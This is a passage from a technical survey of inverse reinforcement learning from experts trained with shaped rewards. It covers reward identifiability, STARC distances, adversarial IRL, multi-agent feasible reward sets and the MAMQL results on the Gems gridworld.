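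The design of the progress rewards in these tasks also made them fairly hard to exploit. In furniture moving, the agents earned a reward only when they brought the furniture closer to the target than it had been at any earlier point in the episode, so they could not earn more by carrying it back and forth. In football, the team earned 0.1 the first time it had the ball in each of three zones, so the bonuses came to at most 0.3, compared with 1 for a goal. The results therefore support careful shaping but may not extend to bonuses that agents can collect repeatedly.

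The imitators also had more help than a learner with a fixed set of recordings. Jain and colleagues mainly trained them with DAgger, in which the learner increasingly chooses its own moves while the expert keeps indicating what it would do. This gives the learner corrections in states it reaches through its own mistakes. Behavioural cloning from recordings lacks these corrections, so the scores might be lower and the difference between the two experts might change.

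These results strongly support shaping for a designer who wants an imitator that completes the task. They do not show whether a learner could infer the right objective from the same experts, because the scores measure only how often the imitators succeeded.

Suppose the football team can take a long shot that scores 60% of the time or carry the ball through all three zones and score 55% of the time. Under R, the long shot is better. With the bonuses, carrying the ball is worth 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.85, while the long shot is worth 0.7 if the team collects only the first bonus. A perfect imitator of the shaped team would score 0.55 instead of 0.60, a difference that would be easy to miss in a table of results. But a learner that assumed the team's choice was optimal for R would conclude that carrying the ball was valuable in itself or scored more often than it does.

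## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers from a shaped expert

A learner that clones a shaped expert copies whatever the shaping did to the expert's actions. If a distance penalty taught the expert to walk past a gem of its own colour, the clone walks past it too. An IRL learner instead looks for a reward that makes walking past the gem a good choice. It can then use that reward on other boards, where the reward may lead to mistakes the expert never made.

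Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, illustrate the benefit of a reusable reward with the task of predicting drivers' routes. With |S| junctions and |A| roads out of each, cloning needs |S|²|A| parameters to cover every destination. A reward needs only |S||A|, because a planner can compute the route to any destination. For 25 junctions with four roads each, cloning needs 2,500 parameters and a reward needs 100.

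### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards fit an expert's behaviour under three common behavioural models, when the learner has unlimited recordings and knows both the dynamics and the discount factor. In the simplest model, the expert always takes an optimal action. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert follows a softmax policy based on the optimal Q-values. A *maximum-causal-entropy* expert also follows a softmax policy, but its Q-values include a bonus for keeping later choices random.

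If the expert is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy, its behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for any potential function Φ. The other is redistribution over next states, which changes how the reward depends on where an action leads but preserves each action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to each of two cells half the time, a reward of 1 in both cells is equivalent to 2 in one and 0 in the other. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that has zero probability.

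The reason is easiest to see for a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions in the same state gives the difference between their Q-values, but nothing in the behaviour compares Q-values across states. The learner therefore knows the Q-values except for one number per state. Once it picks those numbers, the Bellman equation gives the expected reward of each action:

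expected reward = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s', a')].

Lowering all the Q-values in each state by Φ(s) changes this expected reward by γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. The equation also does not determine how the expected reward is divided among the possible next states, and changing that division is redistribution. The eight cells without the gem on the three-by-three board have four moves each, so there are 32 expected rewards. The expert's behaviour gives 24 independent constraints on them, which leaves eight free numbers, one potential per cell.

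Neither kind of change affects how the reward ranks policies in the original environment, so a learner that stays in that environment can use any reward that fits the behaviour.

An expert that always takes the best action reveals less about its reward than a softmax expert does. In the detour example, an agent can collect its own gem on the way to a purple one. If the expert always takes the best action, its detour shows only that its own gem is worth more than about 0.50. A softmax expert sometimes skips the detour, and how often it does so also shows how much better the detour is.

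### An expert trained with potential-based shaping

Correct potential-based shaping does not change a softmax policy, so an expert that has converged to the Boltzmann-rational policy for R + F also follows the one for R. The same is true of a maximum-causal-entropy expert. The demonstrations are the same as an unshaped expert's, so a learner cannot tell from them whether the designer used shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of demonstrations can distinguish two rewards that produce the same behaviour.

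The learner might return R, R + F, or R shaped by a potential that the designer never used. These rewards rank policies identically on the original board, but some are much easier to learn from than others. A learner that returns R brings back the sparse reward that made shaping necessary. Many IRL methods choose a reward by comparing the expert's total reward with the learning agent's. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both totals, so the comparison does not favour a well-shaped reward over a sparse one. Sapora and colleagues therefore add a separate step, an evolutionary search for a potential that speeds up retraining.

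They also found that rewards from modern IRL methods often produced agents far weaker than the expert, even in the original environment. Older methods train an agent fully each time they revise the reward. Newer ones save time by training it only a little between revisions, so they may never train an agent from scratch on the final reward. Combining several reward models, occasionally resetting the agent's policy and using a more stable loss improved the results.

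Shaping can still affect the recordings if it leads the expert to settle on one of several equally good actions, such as always going up first on the three-by-three board. A learner that treats this choice as a preference will infer that up is better than right. Skalse and Abate prove that when an expert shows only some of its optimal actions, its behaviour does not even determine which policies are optimal.

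### An expert trained with a heuristic bonus

If F is a heuristic bonus, a Boltzmann-rational expert follows the softmax policy for R + F, which usually differs from the one for R. A perfect IRL method then recovers R + F, up to potential shaping and redistribution, rather than R, the reward the designer wanted.

The detour example shows the size of the error when each move carries a penalty of c for every cell still between the agent and the purple gem. Suppose that β is 10 and the learner is given this value. Suppose also that the learner's reward function has no term for distance, so it can fit the expert's choice between the routes only by adjusting the value of the agent's own gem.

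| Distance penalty c | Detours for each direct route | Inferred value of own gem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

With a penalty of 0.05, the detour is still the better route under the training reward, so an expert that always took the best action would behave as it would under R. A softmax expert behaves differently, because the penalty shrinks the detour's advantage from 0.498 to 0.087. The learner therefore estimates that the agent's own gem is worth 0.59, and more recordings make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

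A learner with a more flexible reward function could represent the distance penalty and recover it in full, which might be worse on a new board. Suppose the agent stands one cell from the purple gem but cannot reach it because of a wall, and a gem of the agent's own colour lies five cells further away. Under R, the agent should collect the gem of its own colour. With γ = 0.95 and a recovered penalty of 0.1 per cell, that gem adds 0.81 to the return, but the penalties on the round trip subtract about 2, so the agent stays by the wall.

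### Measuring the difference between two rewards

Summing the squared differences between R-hat and R is a misleading way to compare them, because shaping can make the sum large without changing the optimal policies. On the three-by-three board, let Φ be minus the number of moves left. Over the 32 possible moves, the squared error between R and R + F is 21.9, while the error between R and a reward of zero everywhere is only 2. The error between R and −R is 8, so this measure places a reward that punishes the agent for reaching the gem closer to R than R + F, which has the same optimal policies as R.

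Scale causes a similar problem. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a huge error without changing how the reward ranks policies. A very small reward and its negative are almost identical by this measure, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate instead use *STARC* distances, which first remove the differences that do not matter. One version starts by choosing a fixed policy and calculating its value V in each state, separately for each reward. It then replaces the reward for every action with

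E[R + γV(s') − V(s)].

Taking the expected value removes redistribution. Adding potential-based shaping to R lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping cancels too. Dividing the adjusted rewards by their overall size then removes scale. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two resulting rewards. It is 0 if the two original rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

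Unlike squared error, the STARC distance also bounds the loss from using a wrong reward. Suppose someone uses R-hat to choose between two policies and picks the one that is worse under R. The loss under R, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some pair of policies, it is also at least another constant times that distance.

### Moving to a new discount factor or new dynamics

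A STARC distance applies to only one set of dynamics and one discount factor. Two rewards that are equivalent in one environment can be opposites in another, even when the environments have only two states.

In state A or state B, the agent can either stay or switch to the other. Staying in A earns 1 and every other action earns 0. The expert's discount factor is 0.9, so its best policy from A is to stay there, for a return of 10. Let R-hat be R plus potential-based shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 100:

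| Action | R | R-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 90 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −10 |
| Switch from B to A | 0 | −100 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that switches to B and stays there gains 90 at once and then loses 10 on every later move. The discounted losses total 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90, so they exactly cancel the gain, and staying in A is still best.

With a discount factor of 0.8, the later losses add up to only 0.8 × 10/0.2 = 40. Moving to B and staying there now has a return of 50, compared with 5 for staying in A. The agent therefore moves to B and stays there, which is the worst it can do under R. If the fixed policy is to always stay in the current state, the STARC distance between R and R-hat is 0 at the old discount factor and 0.998 at the new one.

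If B has potential X and the discount factor changes from γ to γ', moving to B becomes better when X(γ − γ') is greater than 1, so a smaller change in the discount factor requires a larger potential. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, any potential above 100 is enough. A negative potential has the same effect if the discount factor increases. The recordings are consistent with all of these potentials.

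Redistributed reward can cause trouble when the dynamics change. Suppose a lock now keeps the agent in A when it tries to switch to B, and R-hat gives 90 for each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. At the original discount factor, trying to switch forever returns 900, compared with 10 for choosing to stay in A. The lock would do no harm if R-hat gave the 90 only for arriving in B and otherwise followed the shaping formula, because correct potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics. But the expert's attempts always succeeded, so the reward for a failed attempt can't be inferred from its behaviour.

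Skalse and Abate give a similar example on a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and its other moves slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If leftward moves earn the negatives of these rewards, the two functions are equivalent on the slippery grid. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the first rewards going right while the second rewards going left.

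They prove that such failures are always possible. Whatever the expert's behaviour, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for any change in the dynamics, even in a single state. It also holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

These worst-case results cover all possible rewards, but a learner may know more about R. For instance, if R rewards only one particular move, potential shaping cannot turn it into another reward that also rewards only one move. Looking for the sparsest reward that fits the expert's behaviour could therefore recover R from an expert trained with a dense potential. This search would not remove a heuristic bonus, because R would not fit the behaviour of an expert trained with that bonus.

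Recording experts in more than one environment can also help. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics reveal a reward that transfers to any dynamics. With a single expert, the paper's guarantee is also conditional and covers only small changes in the dynamics. If both experts trained with the same heuristic bonus F, however, they would share the reward R + F rather than R.

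### Learning the potential separately

*Adversarial IRL* (AIRL) tries to remove unwanted shaping by learning a reward and a potential at the same time. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to tell an expert's moves from those of a learning agent, while the agent learns to make moves that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier gives each move a score f and estimates the probability that it came from the expert as

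exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent would have chosen this action. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible estimate is one half for every move, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing the action.

Under the maximum-causal-entropy model, this logarithm is the action's *advantage*, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. The advantage equals R shaped with the expert's own value function as the potential. It works as a reward in the original environment, but mainly because it rewards whatever the expert would have done there. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two terms:

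f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

If every action has a predictable result and R depends only on the state, the advantage is R(s) + γV(s') − V(s). The split then fits it exactly with g = R and h = V, apart from constants. The user keeps g as the recovered reward and discards h. The constant in g, like any constant added to a reward, is harmless only if the agent cannot end the episode early.

The dynamics also have to rule out any other solution for g. Suppose R plus some extra reward e(s) fits the behaviour equally well. Then e(s) must equal γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some potential Φ and every s' that the agent can reach from s in one move. Since e(s) does not depend on which move the agent makes, all these states s' must have the same potential. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one move. If chains of these links connect all the states, Φ is constant, and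 so is e. Fu and colleagues call this requirement on the links the *decomposability condition*.

Some gridworlds fail this condition. One example is a board that wraps around at the edges, with an even number of cells on each side and no way for the agent to stay put. If its cells are coloured like a chessboard, every step takes the agent to the other colour, so the links connect only cells of the same colour, and black and white cells can have different potentials. On the three-by-three board, bumping into a wall keeps the agent in its cell, which links the two colours.

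When these conditions hold and the expert trained with potential-based shaping, g equals R plus a constant, whatever potential the designer used. AIRL does not recover that potential, because h becomes the value function for R.

A heuristic bonus, by contrast, can end up in g. A penalty for distance from a purple gem is a function of the state, like R, so the split does not move it into h. Some bonuses fit neither term, such as a reward for approaching the gem with no penalty for moving away. In that case, g can at best approximate the training reward.

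Fu and colleagues trained their experts on the true reward, without added shaping, and tested whether the recovered rewards transferred to new dynamics. In random environments with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward term g depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage, and agents trained on it under new dynamics did only slightly better than random.

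The researchers then moved a wall in a maze so that it blocked the expert's usual path. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led agents to the goal. Agents trained with the other methods tried to follow the old path. In another test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Agents trained on the recovered state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for agents trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the expert.

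*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the decomposability condition is not enough when actions have random results. In its example, two of three states are dead ends, and the third leads to any of the three with equal probability. All the states are linked, but the two dead ends can have different potentials because only the average potential after each action has to match.

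Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses. The matrix P − I must have rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of the expert's transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. In effect, the environment must not contain two or more separate regions that the expert can never leave once it enters them. They argue that AIRL then recovers R up to a constant as the discount factor approaches 1.

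This condition is not sufficient either. Suppose there are two states and a coin flip decides the next one, whatever the agent does. The rank is 1, as required, but every policy is optimal under every state-only reward, so nothing about R can be inferred from the expert's behaviour. AIRL's guarantee is therefore much more reliable when actions have predictable results.

### When the learner is wrong about the expert

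So far the learner has had the correct behavioural model, but real experts rarely follow a softmax policy exactly. Skalse and Abate show that some errors in the model are harmless. A learner that assumes the wrong β recovers a reward of the wrong scale, which still ranks all policies correctly. A learner that uses the Boltzmann-rational model also finds the right optimal policies from any expert that takes every action at least occasionally and the optimal ones most often.

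An expert trained with ε-greedy exploration may choose suboptimal actions at a rate that doesn't depend on how much worse they are. With four actions, one of them optimal, and ε = 0.1, it takes the best action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5%. A learner that assumes a softmax policy with β = 10 will infer that each of the other actions is 0.36 worse than the best one, whether the true difference is 0.07 or 5. The recovered reward has the right optimal policies in the original environment, but it can rank suboptimal policies wrongly.

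The same results apply to shaping, because a learner that assumes the expert trained on R has the wrong model if the expert trained on R + F. If a small bonus leaves the best actions the same in every state, a flexible learner can still recover a reward with the right optimal policies. That reward ranks all policies correctly only if R + F does too. According to Skalse and Abate, a model that assumes the expert always takes the best action is not robust to any error of this kind.

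Errors about the discount factor are more serious. Suppose an unshaped expert in the detour example used a discount factor of 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.9. Reaching the purple gem two moves later lowers its discounted value by about 0.83 with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.50 with 0.95. The learner therefore overestimates how much the detour loses, and it has to value the agent's own gem at about 1.33 instead of 1 to explain why the expert takes it. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics, however small the error, no guarantee can keep the STARC distance below 0.5. The only exception for the discount factor is again an environment where actions don't affect where the agent goes.

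They also show that two almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards. If a reward R is very small, softmax experts with rewards R and −R both act nearly at random. Requiring rewards to have a certain size does not solve this, because adding a large potential to both rewards makes them larger without changing either policy. A small error in estimating the expert's policy from a limited number of recordings could therefore reverse the inferred reward.

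Zhang and colleagues describe a mismatch that can arise in AIRL between the expert's training algorithm and the learner's. Some algorithms add a bonus for random behaviour. If the learner's algorithm does this and the expert's did not, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the original dynamics. They recommend recovering the reward with an algorithm that has no such bonus, then training agents in the new environment with one that does.

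These theorems describe possible failures and don't establish how common they are. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved. A designer who trains the expert also has an advantage over someone who learns from people, because the designer knows the expert's discount factor, exploration rule and F, and can record them with the demonstrations.

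## Inferring rewards from several agents, and the Gems experiment

In a Markov game, an expert's partners are part of its environment, so its behaviour shows only how good its actions are against the policies those partners followed. Recordings of two agents that always meet on purple contain little evidence about what either agent would earn if the other stayed away.

In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) study how much a learner can infer in this situation. They define the *feasible reward set* as all combinations of reward functions, one for each agent, under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. A combination belongs to the set if, in every state and for every agent i,

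Vⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ Vⁱ(any other policy, π⁻ⁱ).

Here πⁱ is agent i's observed policy, π⁻ⁱ stands for the other agents' observed policies, and Vⁱ is agent i's expected return. The other agents' policies are the same on both sides, so the condition does not constrain the return agent i would get if the others did something they never do.

### What one equilibrium reveals about a stag hunt

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with a stag hunt, in which two hunters simultaneously choose to hunt stag or hare. In one version, each earns 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria.

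Suppose a learner sees both hunters choose stag every time. Each hunter has four payoffs, one for each combination of choices, so the learner has eight numbers to infer. The learner can infer only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. When hunter 2 hunts stag, hunter 1's payoff from stag must be at least as high as its payoff from hare. Hunter 1's payoffs when hunter 2 hunts hare could be anything. The same is true for hunter 2, so the observation puts two inequalities on four of the payoffs and leaves the other four unconstrained.

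The share of payoffs left unconstrained grows with the number of actions. If each agent has four actions, it has 16 payoffs, and one observed equilibrium of this kind constrains only the four payoffs for outcomes in which the partner takes its observed action.

Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of payoffs that fit the observed behaviour. Each cell of the table shows hunter 1's payoff followed by hunter 2's.

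| Choices of hunters 1 and 2 | True payoffs | Stag always better | Mismatches stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

With the payoffs in the third column, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. With those in the last column, a game about making the same choice has equilibria in which the hunters choose different animals. Switching would leave the hare hunter's payoff at 2 and lower the stag hunter's from −1 to −10. Agents in such an equilibrium would earn nothing under the true payoffs, although the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching to stag.

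The last column relies on ties between payoffs. If the learner assumed that each expert would strictly lose by switching, it could rule out these payoffs, because one of the mismatched hunters could then gain by returning to the observed pair of choices. This assumption would not rule out the third column, and with three or more actions per agent, it would also allow new equilibria among actions that neither expert took.

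### The cost of a wrong equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi measure the damage with the *Nash gap*, the most that any agent could gain under the true reward by changing only its own policy. The gap is zero in an equilibrium. They prove that agents trained on a reward that fits the observed equilibrium can have a Nash gap on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is as large as the total reward in an episode.

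Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose an action at the start. If they choose the same action, they move to a state that gives each of them a reward of 1 per move forever. Otherwise, they move to a state that gives no reward forever. The recordings show both agents choosing the first action, so the learner never sees the state without rewards and may assign it a reward of 1 per move. Choosing differently can then be an equilibrium under the inferred reward R-hat, but under the true reward R either agent could gain 1 on every later move by matching the other. With γ = 0.95, the discounted total of those gains is 19.

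One remedy is to observe more than one equilibrium. If the learner also saw two hunters who always chose hare, it would know that hunting hare is at least as rewarding as hunting stag when the partner hunts hare. This would rule out both wrong examples in the table. Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter definition, under which a reward has to support every equilibrium of the true game. They note that this definition is hard to apply because finding even one equilibrium can be computationally intractable.

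Someone training the experts could get part of the benefit by training several pairs with different potentials, which might lead the pairs to different equilibria of R.

Recovered rewards can still be useful despite this ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi trained two agents to reach their goals on a three-by-three grid, then compared cloned policies with policies trained on a recovered reward. They favoured a reward that fit the experts' behaviour and penalised deviations from it as heavily as possible. Cloning did better at first on the original grid. When they put an obstacle in the middle, one of the cloned agents could no longer reach its goal, and the recovered reward led to better policies.

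A learner also has to estimate the experts' policies from a limited number of recordings. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, prove that no learner can do this reliably for every exact Nash equilibrium. An action that an agent in equilibrium never takes may be much worse than the one it takes, but if the agent takes it even once in a million times, the two must be equally good.

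The payoffs that fit these two agents are very different, but a learner would need about 4.6 million observations for a 99% chance of seeing the rare action even once. The learner can solve the problem if it knows a minimum probability for every action the agents use. It can also solve the problem if it allows for small departures from equilibrium, but the smaller those departures are, the more observations it needs.

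### Experts with only one equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi's main remedy is to assume a different kind of expert. In an *entropy-regularised* game, each agent receives a bonus for acting randomly, with a weight of λ. An agent's best response is then a softmax policy that takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(average Q-value / λ),

where the average is over the other agents' actions. The quantity 1/λ plays the role of β in earlier sections. A set of policies that are all best responses of this kind is called a *quantal response equilibrium*.

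If both hunters have λ = 1 and the true payoffs from the table, each chooses stag about 94% of the time. Because they sometimes choose hare, the recordings contain evidence about all four combinations. This randomness lowers their average payoff from 3 to about 2.66.

In a version of their paper from February 2025, Freihaut and Ramponi work out what a learner could infer from two such hunters. Hunter 1 has β = 0.5 and chooses stag 78% of the time, while hunter 2 has β = 1 and chooses it 89% of the time. Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the partner hunts hare. If both hunters have the same payoffs, then

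ln(0.78/0.22) = 0.5 × (0.89x − 0.11y)

ln(0.89/0.11) = 0.78x − 0.22y.

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which are the true values. Neither of the wrong examples in the table fits. The calculation depends on the hunters having the same payoffs but different values of β. If their payoffs could differ, the learner would have only one equation for each hunter's two unknowns. If their β values were equal, the two equations would be the same.

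A learner that knows x and y can identify both equilibria, but it cannot tell which is better for the hunters. Suppose each hunter received an extra reward of 9 whenever its partner hunted hare. Neither hunter's own choice affects this bonus, so x, y and the hunters' behaviour would stay the same. But hunting hare together would now give each hunter 10, while hunting stag together would still give each 3.

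Freihaut and Ramponi rely on work by Leonardos and colleagues for the claim that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, but this holds only if the regularisation is strong enough. In the stag hunt with the true payoffs, the equilibrium is unique only when λ is above about 0.28. With λ = 0.2, there are three equilibria, in which each hunter chooses stag about 0.8%, 17% or almost 100% of the time.

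Where the equilibrium is unique, potential-based shaping does not change the demonstrations of converged experts, because it leaves every softmax best response the same. A heuristic bonus would change their behaviour. For example, with λ = 1, a bonus of 0.5 for choosing stag would raise the probability of that choice from 94% to 97%.

These results apply to experts that play the regularised equilibrium. The learner cannot get the same information from ordinary Nash experts by assuming that they were regularised. Freihaut and Ramponi also assume that the learner knows λ and that both experts take every action in every state with at least some minimum probability.

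That probability can be tiny even when the equilibrium is unique. With λ = 0.3, the hunters would choose hare only about once in 22,000 rounds. Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound on the number of samples needed grows 16-fold each time the minimum probability halves.

A numerical test repeatedly recovered rewards for the game in which one choice has permanent consequences. Rewards recovered from regularised experts produced no new equilibria in which the agents always take the same actions. They also correlated more closely with the true rewards than those recovered from Nash experts did.

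### Why the learner sees only averages

A regularised expert responds to its average payoff over what its partners might do. If agent 1 takes action a and agent 2 follows policy ν, the learner can at best recover

average reward of a = Σ ν(b) R(a, b),

where b runs over agent 2's actions. With four actions each, agent 1 has 16 rewards in every state, but its policy gives information about only four averages.

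Suppose an agent in Gems is one move from a purple gem and one move from a gem of its own colour. If there is a 90% chance that its partner will be on purple, going there is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on average. The agent would behave the same way if purple gave 5.4 whether or not the partner was there.

Freihaut and Ramponi show that more of the reward can be recovered if it is *linearly separable*, meaning that it is the sum of a part that depends on agent 1's action and a part that depends on agent 2's. Under further conditions, experts from two environments are then enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The reward in Gems is not linearly separable. If it were, the advantage of purple over an own-colour gem would be the same whatever the partner did, but it is 5 when the partner is on purple and −1 otherwise.

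Pairing the expert with different partners can help. Suppose a softmax expert with a known β also plays with a partner that is on purple only half the time. The average advantage of purple is 4.4 with the original partner and 2 with the new one. Together, these averages give the values 5 and −1. This works only if the expert has had time to adapt to each partner.

### How MAMQL infers a reward

Haynam and colleagues designed Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations (MAMQL) to infer several agents' rewards and train their policies at the same time. "Marginal" refers to averaging over the other agents' actions.

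The method begins with a *critic* for each agent, a learned function that estimates Q-values. A full critic would need a separate estimate for every joint action. MAMQL instead learns the average

Q̄(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) Q(s, a, b),

where a is the agent's own action, b is a combination of the other agents' actions and π(b | s) is the probability of that combination. With two agents and four moves each, the critic needs four estimates per state instead of 16.

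Each agent then follows a softmax policy based on its own averaged critic:

π(a | s) = exp(Q̄(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q̄(s, a')).

This has the same form as a best response in an entropy-regularised game with λ = 1. If we ignore later rewards, the agent in the example above would go to purple about 99% of the time when its partner had a 90% chance of being there, and about 40% of the time when that chance was 10%.

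With the others' policies held fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so Haynam and colleagues can adapt the training criterion of *inverse soft Q-learning*, a single-agent IRL method. This method learns Q-values directly from demonstrations instead of first guessing a reward and then training an agent on it. Training favors Q-values that imply high rewards for the expert's moves, but keeps down the estimated value of the starting states so that the learner can't assign a high value to everything.

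The last step is to fit a reward to the critic. The Bellman equation for a softmax agent gives

R-hat(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − γE[V(s')],

where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q̄(s, a)) is the value of a state, including the bonus for randomness. A reward obtained in this way is also an average over the partner's actions, so it can depend on the partner's habits.

Suppose R-hat gives 5.4 for stepping onto purple in a state where the original partner would join the agent 90% of the time. If a new partner joins the agent only 10% of the time in the same state, the move is worth 0.6, less than a gem of the agent's own colour. An agent that relied on R-hat would still go to purple. Even potential-based shaping can contribute to this error by affecting whether the original partner learned to go to purple.

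*Multi-agent adversarial IRL*, which Yu and colleagues developed from AIRL in 2019, learns a reward and a potential for each agent, as AIRL does, but treats the partner differently. It assumes that the agents take turns revising their actions, each making a softmax choice in response to the others' current actions. It predicts the distribution of joint actions that results from repeating this process indefinitely.

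In the stag hunt with the true payoffs and β = 1, both hunters would choose hare in about 11% of rounds under this model. In the regularised equilibrium, where the hunters choose independently, they would do so in about 0.4%. A learner could therefore infer different payoffs from the same recordings, depending on which model it uses.

### The results on Gems

Haynam and colleagues compared MAMQL with three other methods, using demonstrations from the same experts, which were trained with shaped rewards. *Multi-agent IQ-Learn* extends inverse soft Q-learning to several agents. The table shows the average returns.

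| Agents | Average return | Share of the expert's return |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 100% |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 90% |
| Multi-agent IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 79% |
| Behavioural cloning | about 4.5 | 31% |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 2.04 | 14% |

MAMQL came closest to the expert. Its return was more than six times that of multi-agent adversarial IRL but only 14% higher than multi-agent IQ-Learn's. Multi-agent adversarial IRL did worse than cloning, so inferring a reward was not enough to produce a competent agent.

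The agents trained with multi-agent IQ-Learn pursued only purple gems, while those trained with MAMQL did not. This difference can't be inferred from the returns alone. If the returns are undiscounted totals for one agent, the expert's 14.42 could come from two joint visits to purple and two or three gems of its own colour, or from about 14 gems of its own colour. Multi-agent IQ-Learn's 11.45 would require about 1.9 joint visits per episode if it came from purple alone. The expert's return is higher by about 3, which is what an agent would lose by making the same number of joint visits but ignoring three gems of its own colour.

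Haynam and colleagues also measured how well each method recovered the true task reward, R, by the squared error between R-hat and R. But the experts had trained on R + F, so a method that recovered their training reward perfectly would still have an error. Squared error can also be large for a reward that has the same optimal policies as R.

In Gems, this measure has a further weakness, because purple gems dominate it. In an episode where an agent makes two joint visits and collects two gems of its own colour, a reward that was correct for purple gems but gave nothing for own-colour gems would have a total squared error of 2. A reward that was correct for both but added 0.3 to each of the 45 moves would have an error of 4.05. The added constant would not affect the agent's behaviour, because every episode has the same length. The first reward has the lower error but would give the agent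 no reason to collect gems of its own colour.

### Did shaping cause the pursuit of purple?

Shaping could explain the behaviour of the multi-agent IQ-Learn agents. If the encouragement to approach purple gems affected the experts' final behaviour, a learner might have inferred too high a reward for these gems, or a reward for simply approaching them. Agents trained on such a reward could well ignore their own colour.

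The main evidence against this explanation is that MAMQL learned from the same experts and its agents did not pursue only purple gems. Shaping therefore cannot have caused the behaviour on its own. MAMQL's result also suggests that the experts collected gems of their own colour, because a learner would have been unlikely to learn to value those gems if the experts had never collected them.

Shaping could still have contributed if multi-agent IQ-Learn was more sensitive to it. If the experts collected their own colour slightly less often than they would have under R, both methods might have undervalued those gems, but only multi-agent IQ-Learn by enough to change its agents' behaviour. The undervaluation would have to be severe, because an agent that valued its own gems at half their true worth would still have reason to pick one up on its way to a purple gem, or to collect its own colour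 when its partner was unavailable.

Other explanations do not involve shaping. Purple gems are worth six times as much as the others, so a method that recovers the largest rewards accurately but misses smaller ones could produce the same behaviour. The methods also differ in how they account for the partner, which affects how they value a reward that requires two agents. Haynam and colleagues do not attribute the difference to shaping. They argue more generally that existing multi-agent methods have trouble balancing cooperative and competitive objectives, and Gems requires that balance.

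Haynam and colleagues do not report the formula for F, which makes it harder to choose between these explanations. Potential-based shaping could have affected converged experts only through the choice of equilibrium, while a heuristic bonus could have changed the equilibria themselves.

The paper also does not report whether F was annealed, so it is unclear whether the experts were still maximising it when they produced the demonstrations. It reports no control with unshaped experts either, so we cannot tell whether multi-agent IQ-Learn would have pursued only purple without shaping.

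The introduction to the official code, USC-Lira's *Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, explains how to install the software, train MAMQL and test the resulting model, but not how to train the experts for Gems or shape their rewards.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

One control is to train experts on R alone, record them and run both IRL methods on the recordings. This would remove F, but it could also change the experts' convention. Unshaped experts might rarely meet on purple, which would give a learner little evidence about the joint reward. If multi-agent IQ-Learn then stopped pursuing purple, the reason could be the new convention rather than the absence of F.

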